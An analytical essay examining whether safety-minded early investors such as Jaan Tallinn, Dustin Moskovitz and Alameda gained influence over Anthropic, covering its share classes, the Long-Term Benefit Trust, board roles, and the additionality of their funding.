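Jaan Tallinn explained his investments in AI labs to Semafor by saying, "I want to displace money that doesn't care." He also wanted somebody inside who would raise his concerns. An investor can help by replacing a greedier one and not demanding quick products, but raising concerns helps only if it changes the minds of the people who run the company.

The case for investing to gain influence depends on the lab being able to raise money elsewhere, so that refusing to invest would not stop it. Founders ignore most advice from strangers, but an early investor has often known them for years and backed them when few others would. She is also more believable than an outside critic when she asks for caution, because she will lose money if caution hurts the company. The influence may cost her nothing, since she may later sell her shares for much more than she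 paid, while a donor to safety research never gets the money back. On these assumptions, even a small chance of changing one important decision, such as whether to release a dangerous model, would justify buying the shares.

She still has to get her concern to the people making that decision. She could do this by voting, getting a director or an observer onto the board, talking to the founders in private, or criticising the company in public.

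### Votes

Votes help an investor who has enough to elect a director or block a deal. The safety-minded investors in Anthropic's Series A may have come close to having enough in 2021. Later funding rounds diluted their votes, and the share structure Anthropic adopted for its listing removed most of their remaining voting power. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes five classes of stock.

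| Class | Who holds it | Claim on profits | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other ordinary shareholders | Yes | One per share, with 49.9% of the general vote between them |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | Yes | None, except where the law requires one |
| F | A company of the seven co-founders (a single share) | No | 50.1% of the general vote |
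| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (a single share) | No | Elects and removes four of the seven directors |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | No | Only on certain limited matters |

The general vote decides most shareholder questions and elects the other three directors. The founders' single share has a majority of that vote, so the founders and the trust together choose the whole board. Lichtenberg quotes the filing's warning that Class A holders generally cannot affect any outcome "regardless of how they vote". No share class gives the early backers extra rights. If Tallinn still has his shares, they presumably give him no more influence than the same number bought on the stock market.

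Suppose an early backer still owns 0.5% of Anthropic, all of it in Class A. Amazon and Google together have 28% of the company in Class N, so Class A makes up at most 72% of the shares:

her share of the general vote ≈ 49.9% × (0.5 ÷ 72) ≈ 0.35%

The founders own about 12.6% of the company. By the same method, their ordinary shares give them nearly 9% of the general vote, for a total of about 59%.

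Her votes could matter if most of the founders cannot agree on how to use their special share. Its votes then divide in the same proportions as the Class A votes, so the ordinary shareholders decide. The special share also disappears if the company that holds it has fewer than three founders left in it for 90 days. Until then, the founders can give away nearly all their stock and keep control. Each has pledged to give away 80%, and Lichtenberg calculates that they would keep control even if they gave away 98%.

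This arrangement is common among technology companies, so it is not a sign of unusual concern about safety. Lichtenberg cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock.

The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reports that Anthropic asked its shareholders, who included the earlier investors, to approve the change. A safety-minded shareholder could reasonably have agreed, since otherwise fund managers with no interest in AI risk could outvote founders who had worried about it for years. But she would have given up most of her remaining power.

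Giving shares to charity can increase the voting power of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) describes two irrevocable proxies, filed with the prospectus, under which Amodei votes the shares of two charities. A backer who gives stock to a charity with such an agreement helps fund its work but also gives Amodei her votes, even though she may have hoped to restrain him.

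Amazon and Google have no general vote either, but they do have contractual rights. According to Rijo, Google can tie $30 billion of its funding to revenue targets. Zinner adds in *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026) that suppliers' contracts set out when Anthropic can draw financing, which deliveries unlock payments and what happens if it does not pay its rent. He notes that having these rights does not prove a supplier has used them to apply pressure. Even so, Anthropic needs these companies' chips and money every month, whereas it has not needed its first investors' money for years.

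### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

The trust comes closest to what a safety-minded backer might have asked for, because it lets people without a financial stake replace most of the board. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the company wanted its directors to balance profit against the public benefit when their decisions would have consequences far beyond Anthropic. The company created the trust's special class of stock in 2023, when it closed its Series C round, which Spark Capital led.

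The trust gained power in stages. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, it could at first elect one of five directors, and that number was to rise to three as time passed or Anthropic reached fundraising targets. Zinner says it has been able to elect four of seven since February 2026, although one of those seats needs additional approval. In April it appointed Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis.

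Investors play no part in choosing the trustees. The existing trustees appoint new ones by majority vote, after giving notice to a committee of Anthropic's board, and each serves a one-year term that the trust can renew without limit. Anthropic's founders helped select the first group. In *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, says the founders' role could help preserve the mission or raise doubts about the trustees' independence, and calls the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

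At the listing, one of the five trustee positions was empty. The four trustees were Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine of the Center for a New American Security; the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke; and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs. Shah used to be a managing director of GiveWell, a charity evaluator with close links to effective altruism, but none of the four became known for work in AI safety. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a body for good governance, not for AI safety.

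Expertise in alignment may matter less for trustees than it seems. Much of their job is to notice when managers are being evasive, and a former central banker may be as good at this as an alignment researcher. But Tallinn had wanted someone to represent his particular worries, and Luke Muehlhauser, the director he argued for in 2021, came much closer to that than any current trustee does.

The trust's independence from Anthropic's management is also open to question. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* that the trustee Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California judge, left in August 2026 to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. Nothing suggests that the prospect of a job affected his decisions as a trustee. But trustees who can move into senior jobs at the company they oversee have a reason to stay on good terms with its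 management. A waiting period of a year or two before trustees could take such jobs would deal with this.

The trust also works slowly. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that, under the prospectus, the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. They receive reports on a new model's capabilities and safeguards before its release, and Anthropic consults them on changes to its safety policy. If they thought a model was too dangerous, they could advise against releasing it and then replace directors who ignored them, but by then the model might already be in use. Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit rule leaving such decisions to Anthropic's board. At OpenAI, by contrast, the Foundation's safety committee has written authority to halt a release.

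### Who can overrule the trust

Before the listing, Anthropic's investors could apparently end the trust. The forum post *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* drew attention to this and argued that Anthropic had never shown that the trust could do anything its stockholders disliked. In June, just after Anthropic filed confidentially for its listing, Fortune (2026) discussed a Harvard law paper that considered Anthropic's structure better than OpenAI's but noted that a supermajority of the investors could terminate the trust.

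This rule gave safety-minded investors a use for their votes. Their stakes were too small to run Anthropic, but they could help protect the trust from other investors. If ending it took 75% of the votes, for example, holders of just over 25% could have saved it. Every voting share that Tallinn or Moskovitz owned was one that a less patient investor could not use against the trust. This is the clearest way that displacing investors who don't care about safety could have worked. There is no sign that anyone ever tested this protection by trying to end the trust.

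The listing seems to have moved this power from investors to insiders. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. The employees' power probably comes from their Class E shares, which Popular AI says carry votes on specified protections. According to Rijo, employees lose these shares if they join a rival. If these readings are right, whether the trust survived a dispute with the founders would depend on Anthropic's current staff.

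Those employees might be better guardians than the investors were. Many of the early ones joined because they worried about AI, and they know more about the models than any outside shareholder does. But they also own stock whose value depends on the company's growth, and in November 2023 OpenAI's employees overwhelmingly sided with their chief executive against the board. Nolan, citing interviews with former employees and others who know the company, reports that Anthropic has at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it has grown to more than 5,000 people.

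The trust could become stronger in the long run. Mowshowitz expects it to run Anthropic once enough founders have left, because the founders' special share will then disappear. By then the trustees' successors would be in charge, and the early backers would have no role in choosing them.

### A director or an observer

A sympathetic director can ask for documents, question managers and vote before a decision becomes public. Safety-minded investors had their best chance to use this power at Anthropic while Muehlhauser was on the board. As one of four directors, he had far more formal power than Tallinn could have had through his shares alone.

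While Muehlhauser was on the board, Anthropic made some of the decisions that safety-minded critics most dislike. It took large investments from Google and Amazon, and in March 2024 it released Claude 3 Opus, which it presented as an advance on the best existing models. Muehlhauser may have argued against some of these decisions and lost, or he may have agreed with them, since a person can fear AI and still think that a careful lab needs money and a leading model. Outsiders cannot tell which, because boards do not publish their debates. He left in May 2024, and investors no longer have an obvious way to choose a successor, because the trust and the founders now fill all seven seats.

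As a board observer, Moskovitz received information but had no vote. Companies usually require observers to keep what they hear confidential, and can ask them to leave during sensitive discussions. An observer who learns of a danger may therefore be able to tell only the managers who already know about it. At most, he can change a director's mind by asking a question.

Observing a board is more useful to someone who also has power elsewhere. Paul Christiano is also only an observer on OpenAI's company board, but he can act on what he hears because he votes at the Foundation, which can remove the company's directors. Moskovitz had no comparable body through which he could act.

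### Private conversations

Private access to Anthropic's leaders may well have been the early backers' best route to influence, because it did not depend on the size of their stakes. Tallinn met Dario Amodei regularly before Anthropic existed and could presumably reach him more easily than most later shareholders could.

It is hard to find a decision that these conversations changed. Tallinn's best example of Anthropic's caution is its delay in releasing Claude, but he credits the company with that decision and does not say he asked for it. He told Steve Hsu that he doubts he can make any AI company act against its wishes.

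Conversations can also mislead an investor. According to a summary, the forum post *What could be more topical on the EAF* claims that Anthropic's leaders repeatedly gave early investors and employees the impression that the company would not advance the frontier of AI capabilities and would release only "second-best" models. Anthropic later released Claude 3 Opus and other models that it described as advancing the frontier, and in the writer's view it never clearly acknowledged that its policy had changed.

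This is one critic's account, and it describes an impression rather than a promise. The founders may have described their plans honestly in 2021 and changed them after ChatGPT made competition much fiercer. Some listeners may also have heard a firmer commitment than anyone made. But if an investor bought shares partly because she believed Anthropic would stay behind the frontier, the conversation influenced her more than it influenced the company. She could have asked for the commitment in writing. Musk made the same mistake with OpenAI, relying on friendship and general statements of purpose.

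### Public pressure

Backers can also say publicly what they want, which at least lets outsiders compare their requests with what the labs did. The best-documented case is the 2023 open letter from Tallinn's Future of Life Institute asking for a six-month pause. Neither Anthropic nor the other labs Tallinn had funded signed it.

Anthropic's policy of not signing petitions is at most a minor reason for its refusal, because the company could have announced its own position on a pause and instead said only that a debate about AI safety was helpful. It had stronger reasons to refuse. A lab that paused alone might have lost ground to less careful rivals, and Anthropic was trying to raise hundreds of millions of dollars that spring. The refusal is therefore compatible with a sincere concern about safety, but it shows that an unusually well-placed investor could not get the lab to support a public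 request that mattered a great deal to him.

Tallinn told Semafor that "Plan A failed" and complained of a "dissonance" between the labs' private concern and their public efforts to avoid doing anything about it. In the same interview he called Anthropic far more safety-conscious than any other lab he had seen, but said he was not sure that anyone should be building such systems. He had come to believe that the technology was moving too fast for even a conscientious company to keep it under control. The best remedy he could see was for governments to cap the computing power that companies may use to train new models, which no investor could achieve through influence over one lab.

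Moskovitz has since reached a similar view. When he called for a slowdown in November 2026, Anthropic was completing a listing and private sale that raised about $117 billion after costs. According to Zinner, Anthropic plans to use the money for general purposes, including computing power and infrastructure, and has about $900 billion of long-term commitments, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure. These plans are hard to reconcile with a slowdown.

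The labs had, however, moved some way towards Moskovitz's position by then. Hornstein reports in *Anthropic, OpenAI ‘Pacing’ Spooks Some Startup Customers* that both companies pledged to slow the pace of AI development before their planned listings. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company whatever its rivals do, but it will accept the other limits only if the whole industry does. Backers who had spent years asking for caution may have contributed to this change, as may the company's own researchers and the public alarm of that autumn, which grew after a former Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, quit over safety concerns. Nobody has produced evidence showing how much each of these mattered.

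Tallinn, who led Anthropic's first funding round, went further than Moskovitz in December. Dina reports that he told the BBC AI was improving exponentially because it was helping to build more AI, and added, "That process needs to stop." A few weeks earlier, Mowshowitz had concluded from the prospectus that this process was Anthropic's core business plan, and that the company expected to lose to its rivals without it. Tallinn was therefore asking Anthropic to give up the plan its newest shareholders had just invested in.

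That week, Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan published the company's figures for pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before later training teaches it particular skills. OpenAI's chief scientist had proposed industry-wide limits based on such measures. Kaplan argued that a cap on loss alone would push labs towards more reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that he thinks may be riskier. His technical objection is reasonable and suggests that Anthropic takes the idea of limits seriously. But the discussion was about the much narrower question of how to measure and slow progress, while Tallinn wanted training to stop.

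He was also addressing governments more than companies. He said that no government had realised what would happen in the next few years unless it acted. The one measure he praised, the halt to an Anthropic release, had come from the Trump administration, and it had achieved more in a day on the question he cares about most than he had in five years as an investor.

### The price of being inside

Investing to gain access has drawbacks beyond the purchase price. Two of Wei Dai's reasons for declining to invest in Anthropic, the signal of approval and the risk of bias, apply even if the company would have raised the money elsewhere.

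An endorsement can influence people besides possible recruits. A politician, for example, may assume that a company with such backers speaks for everyone who worries about AI. Some people in the field strongly object to this. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Nolan that Anthropic was "absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community". On the day of the listing, more than 100 protesters, including Coxon, gathered outside Anthropic's headquarters to demand a ban on AI systems that build more powerful AI by themselves.

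The conflict of interest is harder to observe. A person with a large stake in Anthropic gains if regulators leave it alone, and he may weigh arguments about regulation differently without noticing. Tallinn gives away more when his wealth grows, so the safety groups he funds also have a mild interest in Anthropic's success, even if they own none of its stock.

An investor may also keep quiet to protect his relationship with the founders. Neither Tallinn nor Moskovitz has kept entirely quiet. Tallinn's criticism has become much sharper since the shares became valuable. Moskovitz spoke out in the month of the listing, well after he and his wife had given up their shares. The two men may have criticised the company earlier in private. But a warning from one of Anthropic's main backers might have had more effect in 2021 or 2022, when the company was small and depended on them, than it did in 2026.

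One of Tallinn's critics proposed that a worried investor publish his reservations before investing. Researchers considering a job at the lab would then know what to watch for, and the investor could later hold the founders to specific points. Founders might turn down such an investor, but Tallinn believes Anthropic's founders preferred mission-minded investors to venture capitalists, which suggests he could have tried this in 2021.

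Tallinn accepts that it is fair to criticise him for investing in a technology he fears, at least if one asks what would happen if everyone in his position did the same. Dai doubts that one person's decision is tied closely enough to other people's for that argument to work, and instead bases his refusal on common-sense ethics. His position is simpler, since a person can decline to take part in something he thinks is dangerous without showing that his refusal will stop it.

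### Influence without a public trace

Defenders of the investors can reasonably answer much of this by pointing out that successful private persuasion looks from the outside like the founders' own decision. If Tallinn or Muehlhauser had talked Anthropic into delaying Claude, the public record would probably look the same as it does now. The letter and the calls for a slowdown are also hard tests of influence, since a lab that complied risked falling behind its competitors. Investors may have had more success with smaller requests that nobody would report, such as more staff for a safety team.

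A second reply is that Anthropic suited these backers from the start. Its founders had left OpenAI partly over safety, and they set up a public benefit corporation with a trust that could replace its directors. An investor who picks founders with the right views does not need to pressure them. This is probably the best account of what Tallinn and Moskovitz achieved, if they had any choice of founders. It implies that they had most of their influence when they decided whom to fund, and that this influence mattered only if their money affected whether Anthropic succeeded.

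It also gives safety-minded investors less credit for Anthropic's structure. Spark Capital, Google and Amazon all invested while the trust existed or was being set up, so the founders did not need safety-minded shareholders to get it accepted. Even an investor who chose well in 2021 was judging seven people at a research lab. She could not know how they would behave when they ran one of the most valuable companies in the world, and could not replace them if they changed.

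More evidence about the investors' influence may come out. Musk's lawsuit made OpenAI's emails and Greg Brockman's private notes public, and people learned far more from them about a donor's influence than from anything OpenAI had published. Anthropic's early backers have not sued it. The most useful records would be the board papers and messages from the years when Muehlhauser still had a vote, before May 2024.

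## Would the labs have raised the money anyway?

An investor who backs careful founders helps them only if they need her money. The additionality of her investment is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. Nobody can observe what would have happened if Jaan Tallinn or Alameda had not invested in Anthropic, so an estimate has to start from what other investors were willing to do at the time.

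### A formula for the difference

Suppose an investor puts an amount *A* into a lab, and others would have supplied a share *r* of it if she had stayed away. Then

extra capital = *A* × (1 − *r*)

If others would have supplied 80% of a $10 million investment, the lab has $2 million more because of her. She may also have improved the timing or the terms of the other $8 million. If the others would have taken *T* years longer to pay,

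capital brought forward = *A* × *r*, for *T* years

And if they would have insisted on a price lower by a fraction *d*, the lab would have had to issue more shares to raise the same sum. Valued at the lower price, the shares it avoided issuing come to

shares saved = *A* × *r* × *d*

If the lab would otherwise have raised the money a year later and at a 25% lower price, our investor brought $8 million forward by a year and saved the founders from issuing $2 million worth of shares. Adding these figures together would be misleading, because only the extra capital is money the lab would never have had. Early money can matter a great deal to a lab that is racing others, while a better price leaves the founders with a larger percentage of the company but doesn't give the lab more to spend.

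The replacement share *r* can also be negative. A respected investor who commits early may persuade others to invest, so the lab's capital increases by more than she put in.

In an oversubscribed round, investors offer more money than the company will accept. If one of them drops out, the company takes a little more from the rest, usually at the same price and within days. An investor who joins such a round therefore adds close to zero extra capital, and the other two amounts are also close to zero. She changes only who holds the shares and any votes, access and profits that come with them.

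If others would have supplied the money anyway, a safety-motivated investor has a defense against critics who accuse her of speeding up a dangerous technology, but she also loses most of the credit. The other investors would have funded the lab's safety research too, and a more careful competitor to OpenAI would have existed without her. Tallinn's aim of displacing investors who don't care about safety is consistent with others being ready to replace all of his money, but a claim to have made Anthropic possible is not.

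### What other investors were willing to do

No competing offer to Anthropic from 2021 or 2022 seems to have become public, but people involved have said that raising money was hard. Forbes' *Investing Superstar Yasmin Razavi Turned A $75 Million Check* (2026) reports that venture capitalists were not convinced by Anthropic in 2021, when it had no product or revenue and wanted hundreds of millions of dollars. Daniela Amodei told the magazine that people did not see AI as an exciting investment at the time.

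Anj Midha, an early investor who introduced the founders to venture firms, remembers the fundraising as even harder. According to 20VC's *Anj Midha on Investing $300M into Anthropic* (2026), 21 of 22 venture capitalists turned the company down. Podcast Digest's *The Early Days of Anthropic & How 21 of 22 VCs Rejected It*, an automated summary of the same interview, adds that most of them asked what GPT-3 was, and that the founders cut their target from $500 million to about $100 million.

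Midha has some incentive to tell a story in which almost everyone else missed the opportunity. The summary also credits Bankman-Fried and Amazon with helping to complete the first round, although both invested later. Still, the account agrees with Amodei's. It also casts some doubt on Tallinn's belief that the founders wanted to keep venture capitalists out of their early plans, because founders who meet 22 venture firms are at least considering their money.

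A company needs only one firm to lead a round, so 21 refusals don't prove that Anthropic would have raised nothing. The size of the round is a stronger reason to doubt that it would have raised the money anyway. Tech Brew's *Ex-OpenAI employees create Anthropic, an AI safety and research startup* (2021) calculated that the $124 million round was 6.5 times the average Series A, which puts the average at about $19 million. A willing firm might well have offered several times the average and still left Anthropic far short.

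Other companies started by former OpenAI staff give a rough idea of what venture capitalists would pay.

| Company | Date | Amount raised | Main investors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariant (robotics) | July 2021 | $80 million | Index Ventures |
| Adept (software agents) | April 2022 | $65 million | Greylock, Addition |
| Adept | March 2023 | $350 million | General Catalyst, Spark Capital |
| Safe Superintelligence | September 2024 | $1 billion | Andreessen Horowitz, Sequoia Capital and others |
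| Thinking Machines Lab | July 2025 | $2 billion | Andreessen Horowitz |

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, between Adept's two rounds. Before then, these offshoots raised less than Anthropic's Series A and only a fraction of its Series B. Cohere, a language-model company founded by former Google researchers, raised more, taking in $125 million in February 2022, mostly from the investment firm Tiger Global. By 2024, Ilya Sutskever could raise $1 billion for a lab with no product.

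Forbes reports that most traditional venture firms still stayed away from Anthropic after ChatGPT came out, because they feared spending billions on a company that looked likely to lose. Yasmin Razavi of Spark Capital wrote two long memos to persuade her partners to make the largest investment in the firm's history. *OpenAI Rival Anthropic Raises Funding at $4.1 Billion Valuation* put Spark's deal at $300 million. By the time Anthropic announced the round in May 2023, it had grown to $450 million, with Google and the venture arms of Salesforce and Zoom also investing.

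After that, Anthropic raised money quickly. OODA Loop's *Inside the Funding Frenzy at Anthropic, One of A.I.'s Hottest Start-Ups* counts five deals worth $7.3 billion within a year, including $4 billion from Amazon and $2 billion from Google. By the end of 2023, a safety-minded investor's money was therefore much easier to replace than at the start of the year.

The earlier labs were also hard to fund at first. Thiel and his firm supplied about 70% of DeepMind's first £2 million, at a time when few investors took artificial general intelligence seriously, so replacing them would probably have been difficult. When Musk suspended his donations to OpenAI in 2017, Reid Hoffman covered salaries and running costs. This kept the lab open but did not replace Musk's much larger pledge, and the next year OpenAI raised only about half of what it wanted. OpenAI therefore replaced most of the money it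 needed to survive, but much less of what it needed to grow.

### Alameda's $500 million

Alameda supplied 86% of Anthropic's $580 million Series B, about a year before ChatGPT was released. The calculation below assumes that the other $80 million would have come anyway. That figure is slightly high, because two of the other investors, Caroline Ellison and Nishad Singh, worked for Bankman-Fried's companies and probably would not have invested without him.

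| Assumption about other investors | Replacement share | Delay | Extra capital | Capital brought forward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A poorer Anthropic would have put off later investors | −20% | None | $600 million | None |
| Nobody else would have stepped in | 0% | None | $500 million | None |
| A venture firm would have matched Cohere's round | 25% | 6 months | $375 million | $125 million for 6 months |
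| Venture firms and a cloud company would have shared the cost | 60% | 1 year | $200 million | $300 million for 1 year |
| Others would have paid it all after ChatGPT | 100% | 18 months | None | $500 million for 18 months |

Alameda's money would still have mattered if Anthropic had taken 18 months to replace all of it. Anthropic would have reached the spring of 2023 with little more than its Series A and what smaller investors had added. Forbes writes that the early money from billionaires was enough to build a first version of Claude, but not to train it fully. With much less money, Anthropic might have had no working model to show investors when ChatGPT made them interested.

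Full replacement is also less likely than the 2023 investments make it seem, because Spark and Google invested in addition to Alameda. Replacing Alameda's money would have required another $500 million from them or others, and Razavi had found it difficult to win approval for the amount she did invest. If Anthropic had been weaker without Alameda's money and had raised less from Spark and Google, the replacement share would have been negative.

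Microsoft put $1 billion into OpenAI in 2019, long before ChatGPT, so Google or Amazon might have made a similar deal with Anthropic in 2022. Anthropic would then have become dependent on a cloud company a year or two earlier than it did. Safety-minded backers might consider that important even if Anthropic had raised the same amount.

A replacement share between zero and 60% seems to fit this evidence best, which means Alameda gave Anthropic between $200 million and $500 million that it would not otherwise have had. Even the lower figure is more than the whole Series A.

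Alameda may have paid a high price as well. Its shares implied a valuation of about $3.7 billion. The $4.1 billion that Clark reported for Spark's investment was only 11% higher, even though ChatGPT had made language models famous in the meantime. Anthropic had probably issued shares to Google by then, so the price of each share may hardly have risen at all. Perhaps Alameda overpaid in 2021. But prices for technology companies fell steeply in 2022, so a flat price could also mean that investors thought much better of Anthropic than they had before. If others would have supplied 60% of the money at a price one-third lower,

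shares saved = $500 million × 0.6 × 1/3 = $100 million

### A $50 million investment in 2026

Suppose a safety-minded donor had put $50 million into the Series H that Anthropic (2026) announced in May. The round raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion. Fortune (2026) reported that cloud companies had committed $15 billion of the money raised earlier, so other investors supplied about $50 billion. The donor's investment would have been about a thousandth of that amount.

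Anthropic had plenty of offers. Techzine points out that the final valuation was higher than the $900 billion mentioned in early reports. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) cites PitchBook's count of roughly 300 investors by September, some of whom had bought their shares from employees or earlier backers. Point Nine's *Why We Invested in Anthropic* describes how a small venture firm got the chance to join the previous round, at a valuation of $380 billion, after Anthropic bought one of the firm's portfolio companies. When professional investors need a connection like that to buy shares, Anthropic can easily replace one investor's money with another's.

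| Replacement share | Delay | Extra capital | Capital brought forward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 day | None | $50 million for 1 day |
| 99% | 1 week | $0.5 million | $49.5 million for 1 week |
| 90% | 1 month | $5 million | $45 million for 1 month |
| 0% | None | $50 million | None |

The scenario in the last row is very unlikely, and even then the round would have been only 0.08% smaller. Anthropic's annualized revenue that month was $47 billion, or about $50 million every nine hours. The donor would not have affected the price either, because lead investors usually negotiate it and small investors accept it. She would have owned about 0.005% of the company, which a hedge fund or a sovereign wealth fund would otherwise have owned.

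A few days after the Series H announcement, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* called Anthropic one of the few companies that could go public in any market at any time. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, the November listing brought in about $93.5 billion, including proceeds from shares the founders sold.

Investors who buy existing shares, as the buyers of the FTX estate's stake in Anthropic did in 2024, give the company no new capital, whatever other investors would have done. Such purchases can help the company only indirectly, by supporting the share price in its next funding round or by letting staff sell their shares.

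### Tallinn and his critics

In a 2025 online debate about the safety community's support for Anthropic, Tallinn defended his own investment. He said his critics usually assume, wrongly in his view, that AI would not have happened, or not nearly as fast, without his investment. He wrote that "prominent AI founders have no trouble raising funds", and that in most alternative histories venture capitalists would have funded Anthropic from the start, as they did several other OpenAI offshoots.

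Tallinn's main critic replied that Anthropic's founders would have had a harder time starting up without him and Moskovitz. The critic also argued that Anthropic received more than money. Well-known people in the safety community recommended that engineers apply for jobs there, and the company could have lost much of its support base if they had opposed it instead. The formula above leaves out this kind of support because it covers only capital. A venture firm able to replace Tallinn's money still could not have reassured researchers who feared AI.

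Tallinn stood by his view about the money. The critic then conceded that by the year before ChatGPT, venture capitalists were probably interested enough to invest a few hundred million dollars in Anthropic anyway.

That concession now looks premature. The Forbes article and Midha's interview, both published the following year, describe venture capitalists who mostly did not want to invest. As the lead investor, Tallinn may know of offers that never became public, and interest may have grown after he committed. But his comparison with other OpenAI offshoots is much stronger for labs that raised money after ChatGPT than for Anthropic in 2021. Venture capital might have covered half or more of the Series A, but it seems much less likely that it would have covered the Series B.

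If Tallinn is right, he deserves little blame for Anthropic's growth and little credit for its existence. His case for investing would then depend on what he could do as a shareholder and on how he spends the profits.

### If every backer reasons this way

Critics also reply that safety-minded investors can make a difference together even if each is right that others would have supplied the money without her. Suppose a lab wants $100 million. Ten safety-minded investors offer $15 million each and outsiders offer $40 million between them, for a total of $190 million. If one of the ten withdraws, the lab still has $175 million in offers and can raise the full $100 million. Each of the ten can truthfully say that her own money made no difference. But if all ten withdraw, the lab raises only $40 million, so together they added $60 million.

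Tallinn accepts that this is a fair criticism "from the FDT perspective". Functional decision theory (FDT), which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares developed at MIRI, holds that a person should choose as if she were deciding for everyone who reasons the same way. Tallinn said he uses the term casually, to mean judging a general policy rather than a single act. He noted that his policy of investing in AI and spending the proceeds on safety resembles those of Moskovitz and the Future of Life Institute.

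Tallinn had mentioned Wei Dai's refusal to invest in Anthropic as an example of this reasoning, but Dai did not want to rely on it. He wrote that research on decision theory is too unsettled for him to know how to apply it, and his best guess was that one person's decision has almost no logical connection with another's. Tallinn replied that he and Dai could plausibly belong to a group of people who reason alike. Dai suspected that such a group would be tiny, basically a person's own copies in other possible universes. People differ in their attitudes to risk, their ethical views and their trust in others' intentions, and they don't follow a clean decision procedure that someone else might share.

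Another participant added that even if functional decision theory is right, it links a person's decisions only to those of others who believe in it. An investor who refuses to invest because of the theory has no effect on one who has never heard of it.

Dai's doubts are a good reason not to assume that a refusal would change other people's minds on its own. But the critics don't need functional decision theory, because these investors knew each other and talked. Tallinn discussed Anthropic with Yudkowsky and Soares before investing, and Holden Karnofsky reportedly advised Moskovitz to invest. If Tallinn had refused publicly in 2021 and explained why, he might have persuaded some of the others. When a lead investor in such a small circle estimates how much of her money others would replace, she should leave out any investor she could have persuaded to refuse.

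She might still have to persuade a lot of people. In the example, the lab raises its full $100 million until the seventh investor withdraws, so a boycott by only half the group would not reduce the amount raised. Each withdrawal after the seventh costs the lab $15 million.

Broccardo, Hart and Zingales (2022), in *Exit versus Voice*, study a similar problem in the stock market. In their model, a company does a known amount of damage unless it pays a fixed cost to become clean. Some investors care about that damage, giving other people's welfare a weight between zero and one. When they sell their shares, the price falls, which encourages managers to clean up. But selfish investors buy the cheaper shares and undo part of the effect. The only stable outcome is that nobody sells, unless the most responsible investors would be willing to bear most of the clean-up cost themselves.

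That result assumes that investors can see each other's decisions and commit to them. Without those assumptions, Broccardo and colleagues find that selling works even less well. A boycott of Anthropic would face the same difficulties today, with hundreds of investors ready to buy. It would have had a better chance in 2021, when there were few outside buyers and the safety-minded investors could have agreed on it in a few phone calls. They would have had to give up very large profits, though nobody knew that at the time.

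### What carries over from research on impact investing

Finance researchers have asked for years whether investors with social aims change companies. Most of their evidence comes from large listed companies, and some of it applies poorly to a start-up struggling to raise money.

*The Impact of Impact Investing* (Berk and van Binsbergen, 2025) estimates how much it hurts a company when responsible investors sell its shares. The effect depends on how much money these investors have, how many companies they avoid, and how closely the avoided shares substitute for the rest of the market. In the United States, responsible investors own less than 2% of stock market wealth and avoid about a quarter of companies, whose shares move very closely with the rest of the market. Berk and van Binsbergen estimate that this raises the return avoided companies have to offer by 0.44 basis points (0.0044 percentage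 points), for example from 8% a year to 8.0044%. Responsible investors would need to own more than 80% of the market to have a substantial effect.

They also looked at what happened when companies joined or left the index that the largest social index fund follows. Share prices hardly moved.

This calculation fits Anthropic fairly well in 2026, when it could sell shares to hundreds of investors and then to the public, but it fits badly in 2021. Few people were willing to buy then, and the shares had no resale market and no close substitutes. A backer who withdrew at that point could have hurt Anthropic far more than an investor who sells a listed share.

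Berk and van Binsbergen treat new money differently from existing shares. They argue that refusing to fund a project likely to be profitable changes little, because plenty of other investors will step in. Funding a project expected to lose money can have much more effect, because it would not go ahead otherwise. Anthropic turned out to be enormously profitable for its early investors, but that does not show that others would have funded it anyway. Other investors can only step in if they see the opportunity, and most venture capitalists apparently did not see it in 2021.

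*A Theory of Socially Responsible Investment* (Oehmke and Opp, 2024) starts by assuming that other investors will supply unlimited money for any profitable project, which is the hardest case for a responsible investor. An entrepreneur with little money of her own can choose a clean technology or a dirty one that earns more. A fund that cares only about the harm done by companies it owns buys companies that would have been clean anyway, and so changes nothing. A fund can make a difference only if it considers what each company would do without its money and accepts a lower return in exchange for a change in behaviour.

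The fund also needs an agreement that secures the change. Oehmke and Opp describe one in which the fund pays extra for voting shares that control the choice of technology, while ordinary investors hold non-voting shares. Alameda may have paid a high price, but its shares had no votes, so the founders made every decision about how to use its money.

A defender of Alameda could answer that Anthropic's founders already intended to be careful and only needed more money. In the model, if a clean company cannot raise enough money, a responsible fund does the most good by helping it grow. But this result depends on the assumption that clean production is good for society overall. People who think every frontier lab makes a catastrophe more likely reject that assumption for Anthropic, and they think helping even the most careful lab grow is harmful. Broccardo and colleagues make a related simplification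 by assuming that everyone knows how much damage a company does, whereas investors in AI labs disagree about this.

Their more hopeful result is about shareholders who keep their shares and vote. If most shareholders care even slightly about others, a binding vote produces the best outcome for society, because an investor with shares in many companies loses very little when one of them gives up some profit. This could conceivably have applied to the small group that bought Anthropic's first shares, but it does not apply now because the founders hold a majority of the general vote.

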